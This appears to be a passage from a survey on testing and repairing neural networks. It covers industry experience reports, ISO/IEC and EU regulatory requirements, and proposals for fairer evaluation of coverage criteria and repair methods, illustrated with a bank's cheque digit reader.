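You et al. illustrate the fear of new mistakes with a hospital example. Doctors learn from experience where a diagnostic network tends to fail. An updated network may be more accurate overall but fail in cases where doctors don't expect it to, so those who rely on their experience of the old one could misdiagnose a patient. The comparison gave both concerns some support, though the paper doesn't report how many of the 22 developers raised each one.

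Suppliers hear similar concerns from customers. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, written mostly by engineers at Fujitsu, explains that many customers are not IT experts and expect a repaired network to behave like repaired software. Some only need overall accuracy to be maintained, while others want every correct answer of the kind being repaired to stay correct.

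The engineers tested whether they could meet the stricter demand. They trained a network to sort car images into seven classes, using 10,186 images that Fujitsu had collected for security applications. They then tried to correct its mistakes on partly hidden cars and on cars seen from the front or back. They used a simplified version of NeuRecover because nobody had saved the training history that the full tool needs.

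The tool scored each candidate repair mainly by

(share of target mistakes corrected) + α × (share of sampled correct answers kept),

where a larger α makes new mistakes more costly. With α = 6 and a sample of 500 correct answers, each new mistake costs 6/500 = 0.012 points. Doubling the sample to 1,000 halves that cost, and in the trial it led to more new mistakes. An engineer who added data to make the repair safer would have made it riskier.

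The engineers tried 66 combinations of settings, ten times each. For cars seen from the front or back, they found a repair that caused no new mistakes on the test data, but accuracy rose only slightly. It rose even less when such images were rare in training and became common later. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid new mistakes. When they tried to rule out new mistakes in both the training and the test data, the tool corrected very few images, sometimes one or none. These results are probably optimistic, because the engineers searched for settings by hand and reported the cases with the fewest new mistakes on the test images.

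### Data problems come first

Many failures start with the data, and tools that adjust weights are of little use for fixing them. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked people how they test, debug and repair networks. Of 228 online respondents, 172 passed an attention check. The researchers then looked for detailed accounts of practical experience and had completed four interviews by publication. All four interviewees were academic researchers, and only one also reported industry experience, so the study provides little evidence about practice in companies.

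The interviewees described badly formatted or inconsistent input as one of the most common causes of failure, and they often checked the shapes of arrays by hand. One interviewee's model was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, so the interviewee found more data with such names and retrained it. This is also a repair, but the engineer chose the new data by thinking about the failure, without a tool to search for suspicious neurons. The bank could likewise find more crossed sevens and retrain its model.

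An older study with a more relevant sample also found little use of research tools. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 companies and public organisations, all with at least three years' experience. They asked each practitioner to imagine taking over a network that tells blind people which room they are in, and to decide whether it was ready for use.

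The researchers had built several problems into the example. The training images were polished photographs from the web, but users would take their own pictures at home. Every living room in the training data had a television and no other room did, so the network might have learned to recognise televisions instead of living rooms.

Most participants focused on ordinary accuracy. Only two, both very experienced with computer vision, worried about changes such as darker photographs, and only six considered mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. Several said they would not worry about changed conditions because they would try to collect representative training data anyway, but the training data in the example already came from the wrong source.

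Most participants did not know the research on debugging neural networks, and none could say precisely how to weigh different failures against each other or when the remaining failures would be acceptable. Engineers therefore need help deciding when to stop testing, which coverage criteria were supposed to provide but currently don't.

The participants described what they would do with an imaginary network, and they might have found more problems if they had worked with a real one for a week. Balayn and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts. But the format alone can't easily explain the main result, since the researchers had emphasised where the training images came from and who would take the new ones.

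The interviews suggest different obstacles to using these methods. A fair comparison might persuade developers who distrust published results, but it would not reach practitioners who have never heard of the tools. A better weight-repair method would help neither group much if most of their failures came from unsuitable data.

### Tools that don't fit the work

Even engineers who know about a tool may find it awkward to use. Zohra and Johnson's interviewees relied on print statements, their own scripts and services that record training runs. One struggled with the jargon in the instructions for the testing tool Checklist. The interviewees wanted tools to suggest a remedy, such as a lower learning rate, but doubted that one program could handle testing, debugging and repair. One argued that a tool that does more has to make more assumptions, and that one of those assumptions will eventually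 fail. Fujitsu's missing training history is an example of such a failure.

A network is also hard to test separately from the software around it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, collected 87 survey responses and interviewed seven senior practitioners from well-known IT companies. They identified two main problems in running tests: components depend on each other in complicated ways, and a model's performance can get worse after a change. The study predates the widespread use of chatbots, so the main problems may be different now.

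At Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes software for self-driving cars, some teams build functions such as emergency braking on top of networks that other teams train. This dependence created extra work, because the teams often had to update their tests after a network was retrained. *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (Berglund, Grube and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a case study that focused on these teams and drew on tests, team discussions and interviews with nine employees from five teams.

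Suppose a test expects the car to brake exactly 2.0 seconds after a pedestrian appears, and a retrained network makes it brake after 1.9 seconds. The car still stops in time, but the test fails, and the testers have to ask another team whether anything is wrong. Berglund and colleagues recommend test oracles that tolerate acceptable variation, such as one that accepts any braking time between 1.7 and 2.1 seconds. The limits should come from the safety requirement, because testers who widen them until the test passes could hide a dangerous delay.

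The usual measures of repair don't count this extra work. A repaired network can have a negative flip rate of zero and still cause dozens of test failures that someone has to investigate. The study covers only one company, and its interviewees had six months to eight years of experience in testing machine-learning systems, so it can't show how much of this work a repair usually creates.

Other developers of self-driving cars struggle to decide what to test. Song, Engström and Runeson (2023), in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden about finding dangerous driving situations. The interviewees described methods that were hard to implement, unclear criteria for judging results, and inadequate tools. The researchers concluded that companies need to combine several methods, since each has weaknesses.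 They asked for general views rather than project details to protect confidential information, so the interviews don't show how well any method worked.

### A trial at Hyundai

Some companies have tried the research methods on their own data. Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, worked with Hyundai on a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as "vehicle" or "lane". To label such an image, people have to colour in each object. Having three people label every frame would have cost roughly $300 to $600 per second of video at one labelling service's public prices.

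The researchers wanted to know whether surprise, the distance between an input's activation trace and those of the training data, could show which images need no label. Their older way of calculating surprise was too slow for a large training set, so they used the Mahalanobis distance:

surprise = √((a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Here a is a pixel's activation trace, μ is the average training trace for its class, and S is the table of covariances between the trace's values. With one neuron, the surprise is the number of standard deviations between the output and the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an output of 16 has a surprise of 3. The new calculation processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249 for the old one. Both ranked the images in almost the same order.

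Kim and colleagues measured the network's performance by dividing the area where its answer and the label overlap by the total area that either covers. If each marks 100 pixels as a vehicle and they agree on 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. Across 2,186 test images, more surprising images tended to have lower scores. For the road and the things on it, Spearman's correlation between surprise and score ranged from −0.46 for lanes to −0.72 for the road surface. The correlation was weaker, at −0.22, for everything off the road, a class whose areas have no consistent features.

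They then calculated what would have happened if Hyundai had left the least surprising images unlabelled and assumed that the network was right about them. If half the images had been left unlabelled, fewer than 5% of that half would have scored below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. Vehicles appeared in 972 test images, so up to about 24 of the 486 unlabelled ones would have been badly marked without anyone noticing. With a stricter limit than 0.5, more of the unlabelled images would have counted as badly marked, and the saving would have looked less attractive.

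This method also makes the network look better than it is. When the researchers left 40% of the images unlabelled, the true score for vehicles on those images averaged about 0.9, but the method counted it as 1. That raises the average over all the images by about 0.04. A developer could correct for this by labelling a random sample of the unsurprising images, which would also reveal some of the network's mistakes on them.

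Surprise was less useful for choosing new training data. The researchers started with 16,750 images and added between 1,675 and 5,025 more, which they chose for high surprise, for low surprise or at random. High-surprise images helped most when the researchers added only a few, but the choice mattered less when they added more. They trained only one network on each set of images, so the random start of training could explain part of the difference.

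The study is good evidence that surprise can predict performance on a real company's data. It doesn't show that Hyundai halved its labelling costs, because people had already labelled all the images. It also doesn't show that the company went on to use the method, and it didn't test whether simpler uncertainty scores would have worked as well. The study provides little evidence about coverage, since the researchers used surprise to rank images, not to decide whether a test suite was complete.

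### Do standards require neuron coverage?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish documents on testing AI. Their technical reports only give information, but their standards and technical specifications can contain requirements. Companies can choose whether to follow these requirements unless a contract or law obliges them to.

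ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020) describes neuron coverage but, as a technical report, cannot require anyone to measure it. It covers six measures: neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. According to its table of contents, the descriptions of all six and a section on their effectiveness take up two of its 52 pages. ISO/IEC was reviewing the report in August 2026 and had not withdrawn it.

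The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, criticises the report for not explaining how valid the measures are. It also objects to counting a neuron as activated whenever its output is above zero. This can work for a ReLU neuron, but the output of a sigmoid neuron, another common type, is always above zero, so a single image would activate every sigmoid neuron and achieve full coverage. Measurements by Usman and colleagues showed that the definition is not very demanding for ReLU networks either.

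A newer document, TS 42119-2, does contain requirements. ISO/IEC (2025) published it in November 2025 as a technical specification for applying the general software-testing standards to AI. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers choose techniques according to what could go wrong. The published scope doesn't single out neuron coverage. For the bank, the risk of a wrong leading digit would be a better reason to choose a test than a low coverage score.

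Another part of the series, on verification and validation, will cover formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC sent an earlier draft back to the committee in October 2025 and registered a new one for approval in February 2026. ISO/IEC (2023) has already published a full international standard for robustness proofs, 24029-2, which describes how to choose and apply verification tools. A company that follows this standard still has to decide which inputs the proofs should cover.

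### Covering the conditions of use

Vehicle rules are more about the situations a system will meet than about its neurons. Song and colleagues describe SOTIF, a safety standard for road vehicles that calls for tests of all relevant scenarios, especially critical ones such as bad weather or aggressive driving by others. They also describe the EU's approval rules for self-driving vehicles, which require a vehicle to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios where it is meant to operate, including ones developers have not yet observed but can infer.

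This is a coverage requirement, but nobody can list and test every relevant scenario. Two companies could run the same tests and get very different scores if one divided rain into "light" and "heavy" and the other into ten levels, just as a neuron's multisection coverage changes with the number of sections. A list of scenarios is still more useful than a list of neurons, because an engineer can see that heavy rain at night is missing and add a test for it.

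The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes a similar approach in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. The guidance indicates what the agency expects from companies seeking approval, though it is not law.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, is broader. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used. The Act doesn't prescribe neuron coverage or a minimum accuracy. The bank's digit reader would probably not count as high-risk, but a network that judges whether people qualify for a loan generally would.

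### Testing again after a change

Standards bodies recognise that one round of tests is not enough for a network that changes. The contents list that DIN, the German standards body, gives for TR 29119-11 includes a section on model updates, and the report discusses maintenance testing. It is a technical report, so it gives advice and does not set requirements. A draft ISO/IEC standard on robustness, 24029-3, extends robustness assessment over a system's whole life, including operation and later re-evaluation.

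The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This broadly means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the rules, or a change in the system's intended purpose. Providers must also keep accuracy and robustness consistent throughout the system's life.

A repair to the bank's loan network might not count as a substantial modification if the bank had planned and assessed such updates in advance. The bank would still have to keep the network accurate and robust. The Act sets no maximum negative flip rate, so the bank would have to set its own limit on new mistakes, such as rejecting creditworthy applicants whom the old network would have approved.

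## How should testing and repair methods be evaluated?

Researchers have proposed rules for better evaluations based on the weaknesses described so far. Following these rules takes more data, labels and computing time, and some of the rules conflict with each other.

### Comparing coverage criteria

To evaluate a coverage criterion fairly, researchers need pairs of test suites where they know which suite is better. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend nested suites, in which each suite contains all the tests from the previous one.

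That clashes with the rule that suites should be the same size. Researchers can avoid the conflict by extending one suite in two different ways. Starting from the same 1,000 ordinary digits, they could make suite A by adding 200 more ordinary digits and suite B by adding 200 sevens with a crossbar. Both suites would contain the original and have 1,200 images. If the network misreads crossed sevens, a useful criterion's score should rise more for B. But neither suite contains the other, so researchers can call B better only because they know about the fault.

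For this reason, Kim and colleagues want researchers to judge criteria on many kinds of fault, preferably real ones. They note that coverage studies have concentrated on adversarial examples, partly because these became well known before other kinds of fault. The main drawback is computing time. DeepCrime, the tool that plants developers' typical errors, trains each faulty version 20 times. At that rate, the 101 mutants in Kim and colleagues' experiment would need 2,020 training runs, which is feasible for a network that reads digits but not for a large language model.

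Reporting each layer separately can leave two test suites without a clear ranking. Kim and colleagues would accept a single score if developers first put the layers on a common scale. The choice of scale could then determine which suite ranks higher.

A trial should also test a coverage score in the way people will use it. If the score will guide test generation, the trial should run the same generator with and without it, which few researchers have done. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies of generators counted the inputs that revealed errors, but only eight examined what coverage guidance contributed.

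### Evaluating a repair

To prevent data leakage, You and colleagues want researchers to use separate images for making a repair, choosing between repaired versions and running the final test. This leaves fewer images for the final test. For example, You and colleagues gave half of each dataset's test images to the repair methods, which makes the sampling error on the other half about 41% larger than it would be on the full set.

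Even they could not follow the rule completely. ImageNet's official test set has no public labels, so they used 50,000 training images to choose between repaired versions. The pre-trained network had presumably already learned from those images, so its performance on them is a poor guide to how it would behave on new photographs.

They also ask for results on robustness, fairness and backward compatibility, since accuracy can rise while any of these gets worse. This requires extra information about the data, and only two of their five datasets had groups for measuring fairness. No method did best on every measure, so researchers could emphasise whichever measure suits their method. Researchers can prevent this by setting limits before the first repair, such as a negative flip rate of at most 0.2%.

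Averaging over more runs gives a more precise repair rate. Over You et al.'s three runs, INNER's average repair rate of 8.85% on CIFAR-10 had a standard error of about 3.6 points. Twenty runs would reduce it to about 1.4. Comparing 16 methods in pairs takes 120 tests, and about six would look significant at the 5% level even if all the methods were equally good. You et al. therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences reported as significant.

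### Building a benchmark of real faults

According to Jahangirova and colleagues, a benchmark should keep the original faulty code, training data and fix, and its creators should check that the fault reproduces. Small changes to the original can add a second fault. For example, the creators of the DeepLocalize benchmark sometimes shortened training or reduced the training data, either of which can lower accuracy by itself. A repair tool could then get credit for undoing that change instead of finding the developer's mistake.

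Realism and reproducibility conflict when the original software is out of date. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend containers, which store a program together with the exact software it needs. But they ran most of the faults on recent software, partly because a benchmark for new tools should work with recent versions. A container preserves the fault, but the software inside it may be too old for the tool being evaluated. Keeping an original and an updated copy would solve this, but it would require maintaining both and checking that they fail in the same way.

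A strict reproducibility check also tends to exclude small faults. Jahangirova and colleagues required the corrected program's worst run out of 20 to match or beat the faulty program's best. If the results follow a bell curve, the two averages must be about 3.7 standard deviations apart to have an even chance of passing. For a digit reader whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between training runs, the fault must cause about 37 extra errors in 5,000 images. If 25 of those images are crossed sevens and a fault reduces accuracy on them from 95% to 60%, it causes only about nine extra errors and would almost certainly fail the check.

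This may have happened in Defects4ML, the benchmark with the most realistic faults. Of its 29 eligible faults, 17 did not reproduce, nine of them because the fix made no significant difference. Some of those fixes may be useless, but others may help only on a few inputs. Measuring accuracy on the affected inputs would show which is which, provided the original report identifies those inputs.

Finally, a benchmark can count alternative repairs as correct, as *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) does, but searching for them takes many more training runs.

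### A worked protocol

Suppose the bank wants to know whether Arachne, the tool that adjusts selected weights, can repair its digit reader. The real fault is a training set with too few crossed 7s, and the reference fix is the same set with more of them. Researchers add nine planted faults, such as wrong labels for some of the 4s. Some of these faults combine two errors, because real faults often have several causes.

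For each fault, they collect 1,000 affected digits and use 200 for the repair, 200 for choosing settings and 600 for the final test. They split 15,000 ordinary digits equally among the same three uses. No writer's digits appear in more than one part, because a network could otherwise pass the final test by learning one person's handwriting.

| Stage | Comparison | Baseline | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
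| Reproduce the faults | Accuracy on affected digits | Networks trained with the reference fix | 20 training runs of each version, for 10 faults |
| Repair the networks | Repair rate on affected digits | Fine-tuning, full retraining, and the same search on random weights | 20 faulty networks per fault |
| Look for damage | Negative flips, robustness and fairness | The same three, plus further training without new images | The same 200 networks |
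| Convert for use | Answers before and after conversion | The old network, converted the same way | 20 networks with the crossed-seven fault |
| Run alongside the old network | Digits on which the networks disagree | The old network and a fine-tuned one | Five repaired networks for two weeks |
| Try it on customers' cheques | Wrong amounts that the bank's other checks miss | The old network on a random half of the cheques | One network, about 350,000 cheques per half |

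Comparing Arachne with fine-tuning and retraining baselines that get the same images and as much time for choosing settings shows whether the bank needs a special tool. Comparing it with a baseline that changes randomly chosen weights shows whether its way of selecting weights helps. A baseline that continues training without new images shows how many answers would have changed anyway.

The protocol uses ten faults with 20 networks each, so it needs 200 repairs. At the speeds You and colleagues measured on digits, Arachne would finish them in four hours and Apricot in about 115 days. Researchers with a slow method would have to use fewer faults or fewer runs. Fewer runs make sense if the results hardly vary, and fewer faults make sense if the method is only for one kind of mistake.

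Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe how developers convert models into other formats or compress them by storing the weights less precisely. A compressed model can be less accurate and less robust than the original. Since retraining a compressed model may work badly, developers usually repair the original and then have to convert it again. The bank should therefore measure new mistakes on the converted network.

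For the last stage, suppose wrong amounts get past the bank's checks on 0.10% of cheques with the old network and 0.08% with the new one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 350,000 cheques in each half. This is why the less demanding stages come first and a repair that exceeds a limit should go no further. The result would apply to one network at one bank, so another bank could reuse the laboratory results but would need its own trial.

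### Shared priorities

Researchers who have proposed agendas for this field largely agree on what is missing. Guo and colleagues want standard evaluations with data that reflect real use, including changes in the mix of inputs. Kim and colleagues want a comprehensive benchmark of real faults. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest recording developers' intermediate versions as they work, which would capture mistakes that are never posted on a forum, but they expect this to be very expensive. *AIFaultBench* (2026), a new benchmark from October, offers reproducible real-world faults in AI software systems. Researchers could check it against the same four realism conditions before relying on it.

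Researchers also broadly agree that larger models need study. Guo and colleagues point out that measuring coverage inside a model with billions of internal values is slow, and that most tools recalculate everything when a tester adds one input. They propose sampling and updating the score step by step. For repair, You and colleagues call for methods that work on language models and on agents, which use such models to carry out tasks. Faster measurement would help little, though, if coverage scores still rise almost as much for harmless new text as for mistakes.

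Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue for evidence from complete systems. They found much research on testing models alone but little on testing models within other software or after release. In one study they describe, about 48% of 304 deployment faults arose during model conversion, where tests of the original model would miss them. They also want to measure how well a system does its job, not only how well a model has learned. For the bank, this would mean measuring wrong amounts on customers' accounts as well as accuracy on digits.

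Agendas for software testing as a whole are less specific. *A Roadmap for Software Testing in Open Collaborative Development Environments* (2024) covers process, personnel and technology, and discusses the challenges that language models bring. Its conclusion includes a warning that nobody can predict the next five to ten years with certainty, but no priorities for testing neural networks.

### Cover the network or its conditions of use?

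Guo and colleagues accept that structural coverage, which measures activity inside the network, is only weakly related to what testers want to know. They propose, among other things, improving it by focusing on the parts of a network that respond most to small changes, sensitive attributes such as gender, or unfamiliar data. The argument for looking inside is that two networks trained on the same data can fail on different inputs, which no list of inputs would reveal. Guo and colleagues describe some evidence that this can work, from a 2024 study by Wang and others. In that study, distance-based surprise coverage ranked ordinary mistakes better than uncertainty scores did, contrary to the earlier comparison by Weiss and Tonella.

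Chandrasekaran and colleagues want a measure of adequacy to check that the tests differ somewhat from the training data and that they match the environment where the system will run. They criticise existing measures, including surprise, for ignoring the environment. One tool they describe, set difference combinatorial coverage, finds combinations of features that occur in one dataset but not in another. It could also compare a test suite with recent inputs. If the bank records the country, scanner and pen colour for each cheque, it might discover that no test shows a French cheque from its oldest scanner. An engineer can act on that gap much more easily than on the finding that a neuron never exceeded its threshold.

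Somebody has to think of the features, though, and if nobody records crossbars, the bank will not notice that they are missing. The list of conditions is still a better basis for deciding what to test, but measurements inside the network might help engineers find conditions they forgot. Researchers could test this by giving both approaches the same labelling budget and counting the distinct faults each one finds.

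### Proofs or estimates?

Apart from its use in defending against attackers, a proof is most valuable when failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million independent, representative tests without a failure.

A proof needs a property that someone can write down. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) argues that existing provable repairs work only for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, and only for explicit limits on the output. Avoiding collisions can't be written as such a limit because it depends on what happens after the robot moves. The paper's method adds a model that predicts the consequences of the robot's actions, so that a repair can take collisions into account. Its usefulness then depends on how accurate the predictions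 are, which researchers have to estimate from tests.

Statistical estimates can measure the outcome that people care about, such as collisions or wrong amounts, without a formula for it. Their accuracy depends on the sample, and they go out of date when conditions change. A proof is worth the effort for the aircraft advisories in ACAS Xu, with five inputs and written rules, but an estimate from real cheques is more useful for the bank. Either way, the evidence should come from the converted network, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that guarantees for the original may not hold after conversion.

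### Change a few weights or retrain?

The main argument for retraining, made by You and colleagues, is that neurons work together, so changing a few can disrupt the rest, whereas training adjusts them all. In their comparison, methods that train the whole model took 13 of the 15 top-three places for accuracy, and methods that adjust individual neurons took 13 of the 15 bottom-three places. Retraining also addresses the cause when the data are at fault, as they are for the crossed sevens.

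The argument for changing only a few weights is that most of the network already works. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* describes NeuRecover as limiting its changes to avoid disturbing answers that are already right. Changing a few weights may also suit an owner who no longer has the training data. Retraining can also make models more fragile. In a study that Guo and colleagues describe, this happened because the error-revealing inputs used for training required conflicting properties.

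*Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) argues that fine-tuning, adversarial training and removing weights all rely mainly on correlations, so the fixes often fail to generalise. It proposes intervening on input features or neurons to find out what causes a failure. For example, engineers could erase the crossbar from a seven and see whether the network's answer changes. A change would show that the crossbar matters, but they would still have to choose a repair.

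You et al. suggest combining the approaches, for instance by changing the training data and adjusting weights together, or by penalising new mistakes during retraining. The penalty is easier to try. The bank would retrain on more crossed sevens while penalising the network for misreading other digits it used to read correctly. It needs a good sample of those digits, because the penalty doesn't cover kinds of handwriting that the sample leaves out.
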